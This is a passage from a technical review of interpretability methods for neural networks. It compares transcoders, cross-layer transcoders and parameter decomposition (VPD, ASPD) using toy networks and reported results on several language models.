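Dunefsky and colleagues tested how well they could infer what latents respond to from these fixed weights, without reading any text that activates them. For one latent in GPT-2 Small, they traced the connections back to semicolons at the current token and to years, surnames and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that the latent activates on semicolons between academic citations in brackets, and its top-activating examples confirmed this.

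Transcoders seem to lose little compared with SAEs. In a blind comparison of 50 latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents had an interpretable pattern. In three models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs with the same number of active latents. However, only the transcoders had a tuned learning rate.

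### The $x^2$ layer, seen from its output

Suppose the four-neuron layer writes its result along a direction $e$ in the residual stream. A transcoder only has to predict that result, so all its decoder vectors for this circuit can lie along $e$. The three unread directions exist only among the neurons' values, which the transcoder doesn't have to reconstruct. In the temperature circuit, a latent active on frost and one active on heat would both write "discomfort", and their decoder vectors would show this.

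The transcoder still needs several latents. Each one responds to $x$ with a single hinge, and it takes several hinges to approximate a parabola, just as it did in the original layer. Copying the four neurons would work. So would the following four latents in a TopK transcoder that keeps only the largest value:

| Value before selection | Selected when |
|---|---|
| $x$ | $x$ is between 0 and 1 |
| $-x$ | $x$ is between −1 and 0 |
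| $3x-2$ | $x$ is above 1 |
| $-3x-2$ | $x$ is below −1 |

At $x = 1.5$ the values are 1.5, −1.5, 2.5 and −6.5, so the transcoder outputs 2.5, as the layer does. The two agree for every $x$. The transcoder has one active latent where the layer would use up to two neurons, so the sparsity pressure favors the transcoder's version. A penalty on the size of the contributions wouldn't discourage the split either, because positive contributions have to add up to the output however many latents contribute.

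The top-activating examples would again suggest that the network distinguishes positive from negative numbers. But the four decoder vectors are identical, so a researcher can merge the latents without examining later layers. In a real layer, the vectors would probably be only roughly parallel, and the transcoder has no information about which parts of the layer's output later layers use.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe the same problem in a real model. Their transcoders broke addition into entries of a lookup table, with latents for cases as specific as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They consider this accurate in a sense, but wasteful, and it hides the geometric structure that other research has found in how models represent numbers. Their alternative replaces each latent by a linear map that switches on for some inputs:

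$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\; U_tV_t\,x$$

The function $\phi$ sets how strongly map $t$ is on, and $U_tV_t$ is the map. If $\phi$ is a ReLU, two maps can represent a parabola, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\,x + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)(-x) = x^2$. In the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures of these maps gave lower error than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute. Some maps had a clear role in the model's computation, but many connections ran through maps that respond to words like "is", and those connections explain little.

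### A network with known neurons

Nobody knows the correct features for an ordinary language model, so Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small model whose neurons could serve as a reference for checking dictionary features. The model has five layers and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest values per token and sets the rest to zero. This made the neurons easy to label. Descriptions written by a language model predicted their activity with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well.

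In the middle layer, Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and an SAE, each with 8,192 latents and eight active at a time, to match the layer. The SAE reconstructed the MLP's output from itself, while the transcoder predicted it from the MLP's input. When active, each neuron adds a known vector to the output. For each vector, they found the latent whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity to it, then averaged these similarities. They repeated the test with other sparsity settings.

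| Measure | Transcoder | SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised squared error | 0.01 | 0.038 |
| Cosine with the true output vectors | 0.709 | 0.465 |
| The same, with 4 active latents | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| The same, with 16 active latents | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| The same, with BatchTopK | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| The same, with Matryoshka training | 0.559 | 0.365 |

Both dictionaries did better than chance, since the closest of 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.24. But even the transcoder recovered the neurons only partly. Its average cosine of 0.709 could mean that every neuron has a latent that accounts for half its squared length, or that about 60% of the neurons have an exact match and the rest do no better than chance. The input weights, which determine when a neuron is active, were harder to recover (0.564).

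The SAE's result is surprising because it could have learned the true dictionary. Every output was a sum of eight vectors from a list of 8,192, which is the kind of structure an SAE assumes. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that an SAE can learn directions that merely reconstruct the outputs well, while a transcoder has to respond to inputs as the layer does. They also argue that the transcoder had the harder task, because it isn't given the output it has to predict.

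The transcoder's task was easier than the SAE's in one respect. This network selects its active neurons by applying one linear map to the input and then a threshold, and the transcoder's encoder has nearly the same form. The SAE has to separate eight overlapping vectors in a single linear step. The transcoder kept its advantage in runs with other sparsity settings, so the advantage doesn't depend on copying the selection rule exactly, but those transcoders still shared the linear map.

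The test therefore shows that transcoders do better when the layer is a sparse sum of units, as this one was designed to be. It provides less evidence about by-products, because the SAE's input was the MLP's output, not the neurons' activations. Korznikov and colleagues also compressed the sparse layer into an ordinary one with 1,024 neurons, each of which drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. Training a transcoder on that compressed layer and scoring it against the original sparse neurons would be a harder test, and closer to the situation in a real language model.

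### A latent for one repeated input

A transcoder can also invent a mechanism. Olah demonstrated this with a layer that takes the absolute value of each of its inputs, which two ReLU neurons per input can do exactly:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input was zero most of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned the two expected latents for each input almost perfectly. Olah then mixed in many copies of a single data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The layer treats $p$ like any other input. But when $p$ made up 5% of the data, the transcoder grew an extra latent of the form

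$$p\;\mathrm{ReLU}(m\,p\cdot x - b)$$

which recognises $p$ and writes $p$. With $m = 1$ and $b = 2$, for instance, it has the value 1 at $p$ and stays off unless the first three inputs add up to more than 2. The latents that should have handled those three inputs turned slightly, so that they were off at $p$.

The sparsity penalty explains this. Representing $p$ faithfully takes three active latents, while the shortcut takes one. The shortcut therefore reduces the total penalty in proportion to the frequency of $p$ multiplied by the penalty's weight. Olah varied the frequency and the weight and found that their product controls whether the extra latent forms. Training favours memorising $p$ only when $p$ is repeated and sparsity is penalised.

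Unlike the unread directions in the $x^2$ layer, this artefact comes from the training data and the penalty rather than from the network. Its label would be accurate, because the latent is active only on that data point. Such a latent could be hard to judge in a language model, because models do memorise some texts, and a latent for a memorised text is correct.

### Matching the Jacobian

The transcoder's output at $p$ is right, so the error doesn't show in the reconstruction. It does show in the derivatives. With $m = 1$, and with the other latents off near $p$, the Jacobians for the first three inputs are

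$$J_{\text{layer}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Lowering the second input by 0.1 should lower only the second output, but in the transcoder it lowers all three, as though each output depended on all three inputs.

Olah proposes to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the loss, which is 6 at this point. Computing whole Jacobians for a language model would be very expensive. Instead, one can multiply both by the same random vector $v$ and compare the results, because on average

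$$\|J_{\text{layer}}v - J_{\text{transcoder}}v\|_2^2$$

is proportional to the full squared difference. In the toy model this removed the memorised latent, although the latents for the three affected inputs stayed a little off.

A transcoder could get around an ordinary sparsity penalty by adding latents with steep slopes and very negative biases. These latents would correct the derivatives but, because they are barely active, add almost nothing to the penalty. Olah recommends a penalty that comes closer to counting active latents. He describes the whole note as preliminary.

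He wants a closer match than ordinary training gives, but not a perfect one, because he expects superposition to add small patterns to a layer's Jacobian alongside the large ones. An exact match would make the transcoder reproduce those small patterns too, which would include the interference in the explanation. Nobody knows how much closer the match should be.

Matching the layer's derivatives would not merge latents that share a variable. The TopK transcoder for $x^2$ already matches the layer's slope at every input except the corners, and it still has four latents.

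Large transcoders currently match a layer's computation poorly. In an 18-layer model, Lindsey and colleagues found that the similarity between transcoder and layer Jacobians fell as the transcoders grew, while their linear maps matched better at every size. They point out that the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active latents. A larger dictionary also has more room for special cases like $p$, which might contribute to the mismatch.

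In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined which latents make the two Jacobians similar. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between the Jacobians was about 0.3. Latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both resembled those of a single neuron alone gave a cosine of about 0.3, while all the others together gave only about 0.05. The neuron-like latents made up about 9% of one dictionary but 64% of its activity.

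A cosine of 0.3 does not by itself show that a transcoder has failed, because if the large patterns made up only 9% of the Jacobian's squared size, a transcoder that captured them perfectly and nothing else would also score 0.3. The contrast between the two groups of latents is more informative, and other results support it. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders from different random starts. With 256,000 latents, about 20,400 reappeared in the second run, and 12,600 of those were neuron-like. They also kept only the most active neurons in each layer and corrected the result with a trained linear map. This preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a larger reconstruction error, so some of what transcoders learn seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

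If transcoders mostly rediscover neurons, they will also divide a variable the way the neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues found latents in Claude 3.5 Haiku that each cover a stretch of positions in a line of text. In a transcoder on Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski later found eight clear latents of this sort, seven of which followed the response of a single neuron. The model's neurons already divided the position into stretches, and the transcoder kept that division. Some latents are exceptions, such as those for the colour red, which combine two to four neurons with mixed meanings into a cleaner feature. The comparison also covers only small changes to the input, so other latents might still predict the effects of large ones.

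### Cross-layer transcoders that skip a step

Olah notes one safeguard against invented mechanisms. An ordinary transcoder replaces a single layer and has to produce that layer's real output from its real input, which leaves little room for a different algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders give up part of this safeguard. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues let each latent read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

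$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\,\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

Here $a^{\ell'}$ contains the latents' values at layer $\ell'$, and $\hat{y}^{\,\ell}$ is the predicted output of the MLP at layer $\ell$. The design suits cases where several layers in a row strengthen the same quantity, because one latent can then replace a series of nearly identical ones. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest dictionary for the MLPs of an 18-layer model, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. They warn that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original. When they tested the replacement's circuits with interventions, the results mostly agreed with the circuits, with some deviations.

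A hand-built network from 2026 shows how the mechanisms can come apart. It computes $(a \text{ XOR } b) \text{ AND } (c \text{ XOR } d)$, where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1) \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1) \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1) \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

The second layer has one neuron, $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$. If $a$ and $c$ are true and $b$ and $d$ are false, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, so $i$ is 1. If only one of the two XORs is true, the sum $e+f+g+h$ is 1 and $i$ is 0.

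With enough sparsity pressure, a cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly with no active latents in the second layer. Four first-layer latents each activated on one of the four inputs that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. Another four activated when one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding values. Ordinary transcoders, one per layer, also reconstructed both layers, but their second-layer latents read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

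Setting $e$ to zero in the network on the input above changes $i$ from 1 to 0. According to the cross-layer transcoder, this intervention should have no effect, because the answer comes directly from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

The loss favors this shortcut because a latent that is already active can write to further layers with little or no added penalty. The faithful description of that input needs three active latents, for $e$, $g$ and $i$, and the shortcut needs one. A TopK rule counts only active latents, so it ignores extra decoder vectors. The penalty used by Ameisen and colleagues does include decoder vectors, but it uses the length of all of a latent's vectors joined into one. Ten vectors of length one have a joint length of 3.2, whereas ten separate latents would count ten times. The penalty also levels off for large values, so additional vectors add even less to it.

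### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma 2

If the same thing happens in language models, cross-layer transcoders should concentrate their active latents in the early layers. In one trained on GPT-2 Small with 10,000 latents per layer, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. Ordinary transcoders trained jointly on the same model had similar numbers of active latents in every layer, so the pattern doesn't come from the activations.

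They traced which layers of Gemma-2-2B contributed to its top prediction on several dozen prompts. With ordinary transcoders the contributions built up steadily with depth, while with a cross-layer transcoder nearly all of them came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker because the two sets of dictionaries came from different teams and differed in more than their design.

The experimenters also compared how the ordinary transcoders and the cross-layer transcoder explained Gemma's continuation of a memorised text, the MIT software licence, at the point where it continues a list of verbs with "sell". The ordinary transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Suppressing these latents made Gemma write "selling" instead, and this also worked on a licence they had made up. The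 cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these latents, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation.

The experimenters call this evidence indirect. Because they don't know Gemma's true circuit, they can't rule out that the model does look up the licence and that the grammar is an artifact of the ordinary transcoders. The steering result makes this less likely, but a latent can also steer the model if it only overlaps with what the model uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski add a similar hint from two other cross-layer transcoders, where the latents that wrote most to later layers were also the least similar to any neuron. They also consider their evidence preliminary.

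### Does a wrong mechanism matter if the outputs agree?

One reader of the study objected that a mechanism is only wrong in an interesting way if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. They suggested testing the toy network on numbers other than 1 and −1, which should easily expose the shortcut. The reply was that this test would be worthwhile, but that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. Two procedures for multiplication, such as repeated addition and the school method, give the same answer for every input but work differently.

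The toy network shows how much depends on the choice of new inputs. A single-step formula can produce $i$ directly, by adding up one ReLU for each of the four true cases. The one for the input above is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

For all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, this formula gives the same $i$ as the two-step network. It fails only outside this range. For example, at $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 0$, the network outputs 1 and the formula gives 0. The trained transcoder may use a different formula and fail on smaller inputs. But a test on new inputs of moderate size could miss a shortcut of this kind, while setting $e$ to zero would reveal it.

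The reader's standard seems reasonable if predictions include the effects of interventions. The shortcut is enough for someone who only wants to know the network's answers, but it would mislead someone who wants to edit the intermediate result or find out whether a model works through a problem or recalls the answer.

Another reader asked whether skipping the step matters, given that one layer can compute the whole function. The experimenters answered that this network uses two steps, and that the transcoder is meant to show how the network solves the task. The same reader thought the licence example showed only one missed feature. That is a fair reading of the example, but the argument from the loss is more general. That argument is strongest in a network with 16 possible inputs, where a lookup table needs few latents. With realistic inputs, a shortcut may need so many latents that the faithful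 description has the lower loss.

The proposed fix is to penalize each layer's decoder vector separately, which should reduce the problem if shared decoder penalties cause it. A commenter who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little difference in how the active latents were spread over the layers. Limiting each latent to the next few layers would prevent the longest jumps, but a two-step circuit in neighbouring layers could still collapse into one step.

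### Training for few connections

*sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* combines this architecture with the aim of Jacobian SAEs. During training, a learned mask removes most of the virtual weights between latents, so any two latents are connected either on every input or on none. This method counts connections across the whole dataset, which the Jacobian penalty does not. It also makes the graph explicit, so no threshold is needed to remove weak edges.

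In a small test on Pythia-70M, the latents in one run kept about 100 connections each. Many latents and connections looked sensible, but reconstruction was poor and most latents never became active. More worryingly, the dictionaries sometimes missed the direction the computation used. For example, a later latent might depend only on whether a text mentions an animal, but it used up its connections on separate latents for elephants, lizards, cats and so on, instead of connecting to one latent for animals.

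The post suggests this may be a basic limit of sparse dictionaries, following an argument by Bushnaq. Some later computations need "animal" and others need "elephant", so a complete dictionary should have both. But the direction for "elephant" already includes what elephants share with other animals. If both latents are active at full strength, the reconstruction contains the shared part twice. Reducing one latent fixes the reconstruction, but its coefficient then differs from the value the model uses. A penalty on connections can't resolve this conflict, because the conflict comes from requiring the latents to add up to the activation.

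## Decomposing the weights instead of the activations

Parameter decomposition drops that requirement. Its parts must sum to the network's weights, so one part can respond to "animal" and another to "elephant" in the same activation vector without counting anything twice. The weights also contain information missing from the activations an SAE is trained on. If every row of a weight matrix is orthogonal to a direction, the matrix has nothing along that direction to decompose.

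*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to a whole language model. Lucius Bushnaq also co-wrote the January 2025 argument against decomposing activations in isolation. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), builds on two methods from 2025. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) tried the first, attribution-based parameter decomposition, on toy models. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, added random removal of parts and a learned estimate of each part's importance.

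### Parts that one can remove in any combination

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts and a remainder:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta$$

Part $c$ takes the dot product of the incoming vector with its read direction $V_c$ and writes the result along its write direction $U_c$. The matrix can have more parts than rows or columns, because a layer with superposition may run more circuits than that.

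A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every part a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each token. Training then runs the model with each part multiplied by a strength $m_c$, where

$$g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with importance 1 stays fully on. A part with importance 0 can have any strength from 0 to 1, and changing that strength should not change the model's output. The remainder $\Delta$ always counts as unimportant.

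*Parameter faithfulness* means that the parts must add up to the original weights. This excludes replacement networks, such as transcoders, that can produce the same outputs with different parameters. *Minimality* means that as few parts as possible should be important on each input. This excludes arbitrary ways of splitting a matrix that need every piece on every input.

*Simplicity* rules out the trivial answer that the whole network is one part. Each part has rank one, and a penalty is larger for one part that is important half of the time than for two parts that are each important a quarter of the time. Bushnaq and colleagues added this penalty because some parts seemed to be used in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with $V_c$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

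A lookup table could still meet these three requirements. For every training input, one could make up a low-rank part that produces the right output by itself, then add a final part that is never important but makes all the parts add up to the network's weights. *Mechanistic faithfulness* excludes this by requiring that the unimportant parts can be removed in any combination and to any degree without changing the output. In the lookup table, the parts made up for other inputs would ruin the output if some of them stayed on. Two parts that cancel each other also count as important, because removing only one of them changes the output, even though removing both does not.

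Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random strengths together with an adversary, an optimiser that searches for the strengths that damage the output most. An unrestricted adversary would be too strict for a network with superposition. In the earlier layer with 40,000 neurons, 20 active circuits use 200 neurons, which also serve about 3,800 inactive circuits. If every weight and active neuron has the value 1, the inactive circuits' parts together typically add about 0.6 to a later unit's input, compared with a signal of 10 from an active circuit. An adversary that kept only the parts with a positive contribution could raise this noise to about 15. To avoid counting all those inactive circuits as important, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the decomposition with an adversary that has to use the same choices on a whole batch of inputs.

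### What happens to the unread directions of $x^2$

If the four-neuron layer writes its result along a direction $e$, its output matrix is $e\,w^\top$, where $w = (1,1,2,2)$ is the readout direction that the SAE missed. A single part that reads $w$ and writes $e$ reproduces this matrix exactly.

Suppose a decomposition also had a part that reads $(1,-1,0,0)$, the unread direction that carries $x$, and writes along $e$. Another part would have to cancel it to keep the sum correct. At $x = 2$ the two would contribute 2 and −2, and removing only one would change the output from 4 to 2 or 6. Both would therefore be important, and the decomposition would need three parts where one is enough, so the sparsity pressure removes the extra pair.

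The SAE's division into "$x$ is about 1" and "$x$ is about 2" also incurs a larger penalty. The first neuron is on for all positive inputs, and the third is also on when $x$ is above 1, so if separate parts read them, both parts are important there.

But a division by sign passes every test:

$$e\,w^\top = e\,(1,0,2,0)^\top + e\,(0,1,0,2)^\top$$

When $x$ is positive, the second and fourth neurons are off, so the second part's input is zero and removing that part changes nothing. Each nonzero input still needs exactly one part. The simplicity penalty is even lower for this version, because each part is important half as often as the single part would be. Someone who looked only at the inputs would label the parts "$x$ is positive" and "$x$ is negative", but half of the squared length of each read direction lies outside $w$.

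So VPD's loss doesn't specifically favor the readout direction, and the labels can still include a distinction that later layers never receive. But this error is easier to find than it is in an SAE, because both parts write along $e$, and a researcher who compares write directions can merge them.

### Results on a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, trained on a public collection of text and code. They ran VPD with 38,912 parts available for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices, leaving out the embeddings. About 10,000 parts ended up in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average. The matrices have a combined rank of up to 18,432, so VPD describes each token's computation with about 1% as many rank-one parts as a standard matrix factorisation might need.

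The table shows how much of the model's performance remains. The last column gives the share of training the original model had completed when it had the same loss.

| Parts kept on, without the remainder | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
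| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 parts therefore account for most of what the model does, but a loss of 2.94 means the typical probability of the correct token is about a fifth lower than in the original. The adversary can make the predictions much worse. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 40 after 320. Superposition is expected to produce some harmful combinations, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could resist the adversary much longer.

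When each method replaced all four MLP layers, VPD raised the loss less than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active units, under three ways of counting those units. This comparison gives VPD an advantage because it trains on the model's final output, whereas ordinary transcoders train on each layer's output. When the transcoders also trained on the final output, the best of them raised the loss by 0.18, compared with 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

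However, these transcoders worked only on the kind of input they were trained on. Some were trained on the original activations, others on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. When given the other kind of input, they raised the loss by 1.6 to 3.5, while the increase with VPD stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. This is good evidence that the transcoders had learned to compensate for particular errors instead of reproducing what each layer does.

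To test interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues gave a language model several passages on which a part was important and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's parts scored about as well as ordinary transcoder latents and better than latents from transcoders trained on the final output. VPD's scores were much lower when importances below 0.1 were included. Ignoring these seems fair, since dropping them raises the decomposed model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95.

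Larger dictionaries tend to divide a broad latent into narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. VPD can't easily do this, because the narrow parts would have to be removable in any combination and would interfere when several stayed on. Across an eightfold range of dictionary sizes, the number of VPD parts active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary.

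Bushnaq and colleagues also counted how many units had more than one close match in a larger dictionary. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. This result is weaker evidence than the flat count, because VPD's parts match poorly between runs in any case, which leaves few chances for a double match.

**Agreement across seeds.** They trained each method from several random starts and measured the average cosine between a unit and its closest match in another run:

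| Units compared | Average best cosine |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, ordinary training | 0.61 |
| VPD read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Whole VPD parts | 0.28 |

The figure for whole parts is low partly because the cosine of two rank-one matrices is the product of the cosines of their read and write directions. Randomly initialised parts score 0.01. Still, two runs clearly don't find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the parts from one run can describe the computation correctly, but it would be a mistake to treat them as the only parts that do.

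### Six parts or 150

The any-combination rule also changes what a circuit looks like. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that keeps the model's prediction of "her" after "The princess lost" when all other parts are off, and found six. Four carry the information that a princess is female forward to the word "lost", and two respond to the verb and make pronouns more likely. With only these six parts on, the probability of "her" rose from 0.586 to 0.895.

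When an adversary could switch on some of the parts left out of the six-part explanation, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A search that included such an adversary kept 150 parts, and even then the adversary could lower the probability to 0.443. Many of the additional parts probably suppress other words, so the six-part explanation shows how the model could arrive at "her" but leaves out most of what keeps it from predicting something else.

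### Editing one part by hand

If a part does one job, changing its weights should affect only that job. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a part in the third MLP layer that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on colons in ordinary text. They replaced its write direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

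The edit worked, though conventional fine-tuning did better when it had enough data. With ten examples, a small trained adjustment to the same matrix disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less than the manual edit did. Emoticons were chosen because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, so the result shows that a predictable edit is possible but doesn't show that most edits would go as well.

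An edit like this still doesn't show that the part is the only correct unit. In the $x^2$ network, editing the write direction of the "$x$ is positive" part would change the output only for positive inputs, as expected from its label, even though later layers normally treat positive and negative inputs alike.

### Cost, data and what happens between the parts

The largest model in this work has 67 million parameters, and decomposing it took a lot of compute. The decomposition was trained for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model and 26 times the number used for each transcoder. Based on its published dimensions, the network that estimates importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. Decomposing a new model usually requires changing six settings. The sparsity penalty and the two learning rates, for the decomposition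 and the adversary, need the most tuning.

The result also depends on the data, because a part counts as important only if removing it changes the output on some input the researcher has tried. If the data never use some of the network's weights, training can repurpose them. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, encountered this problem when they applied stochastic parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small with only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They warn that the method can write new computation into the unused weights, which can produce a smaller circuit that GPT-2 doesn't contain.

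They then replaced only some layers at a time, so that the decomposed layers couldn't rely on each other. With this change, they found 96 active parts. Suppressing a few of them made GPT-2 much less likely to name the right sport but hardly affected the other sentence. GPT-2 could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf. This suggests that the parts carried the link from athlete to sport, though a test on so few facts can't show that the parts would stay the same on ordinary text.

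VPD decomposes matrices but not the nonlinear steps between them. In the $x^2$ network, the input weights have a part that reads $x$ and the output weights have a part that writes the result, but the squaring happens in the four ReLUs. Neither part shows that the function is $x^2$. Bushnaq and colleagues trace connections between parts with gradients, which measure only the effects of small changes around one input. They say that their graphs don't yet explain the computation.

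They did roughly estimate how often two parts of an MLP's input weights strongly affect the same neurons at the same time. Most pairs interacted little, which is encouraging, but a few parts interacted with nearly all the others. The second layer had especially many interactions, and they suspect its decomposition went wrong.

A language model wrote each label from up to 30 passages on which the part was important, along with lists of the part's typical input and output tokens. These examples are better than an SAE's in one respect, because the part had some effect on the output in each of them. But they still show when the part matters, not what it computes. One label missed that its part responds to the tokens right after the start of a text, whatever those tokens are.

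### A transcoder as a parameter decomposition

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, showed that the two approaches are closer than they appear. With $v_c$ for a latent's encoder vector and $u_c$ for its decoder vector, and leaving out the biases, one can write a transcoder's output as

$$\hat{y} = \sum_c \mathbf{1}[\,v_c \cdot x > 0\,]\;(v_c \cdot x)\;u_c$$

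Each latent is then a rank-one matrix $u_c v_c^\top$ that reads from the direction $v_c$, writes to the direction $u_c$, and switches on or off depending on the input. VPD's parts have the same form, but the strength $m_c$ replaces the switch.

For the output weights of the $x^2$ network, a transcoder can find the same answer as VPD. One latent with $v = w$ and $u = e$ exactly predicts the layer's output from the four neurons' activations, and it excludes the unread directions without any removal test. The four latents in the previous example came from using a transcoder to replace the whole MLP layer, including its ReLUs, whereas the recast version replaces one matrix at a time.

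A transcoder still differs from a weight decomposition in three ways. Its latents don't have to add up to the original matrix. They only have to work when all the inactive latents are off, so nothing stops them from splitting. And it is trained to match the matrix's output, not the model's final output, so it also has to reproduce results that later layers don't use.

Cao and colleagues also propose activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), which separates the switch from the read direction. The switches have to reconstruct the residual stream's activations as well, so that each part corresponds to an activation feature. This brings back a milder form of the original problem, because the reconstruction depends on everything in the activations, including what the matrix doesn't read.

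They compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models. The scores give the share of trials in which a language model found the odd passage out, with 0.20 for guessing:

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD with a loss on the matrix's output | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Recast transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Recast transcoder with random removals | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
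| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD also did badly in tests that deleted parts to change a chosen feature. On Qwen-3-8B, its edits were no more focused on that feature than random deletions, while ASPD's edits were 6.7 times as focused as random ones.

These results are a reason for caution about scaling VPD, but they don't show that its parts are less faithful. Cao and colleagues took the target features from an SAE trained on the matrix's output, so parts that match features of the activations score better on their editing test. The odd-one-out test has the same bias, since artefacts can have coherent examples. Cao and colleagues also used the same VPD loss weights for all three models, although the method is known to need tuning, and trained on 2 billion tokens instead of 13 billion. Ignoring importances below 0.1 raised VPD's score on GPT-2 small to 0.53, but barely helped on the larger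 models.

The row with random removals is also hard to interpret. That test turned on about half of the inactive latents at random, which in GPT-2 small adds some 12,000 latents to the 32 that are normally active. Nothing required the latents to add up to the original matrix, so there was no reason for the extra ones to be harmless. The drop from 0.54 to 0.18 shows that one can't simply add the removal test to a transcoder. Cao and colleagues left the test out of ASPD, but they still think it could prevent splitting and make edits more reliable, if large models have parts that pass it.
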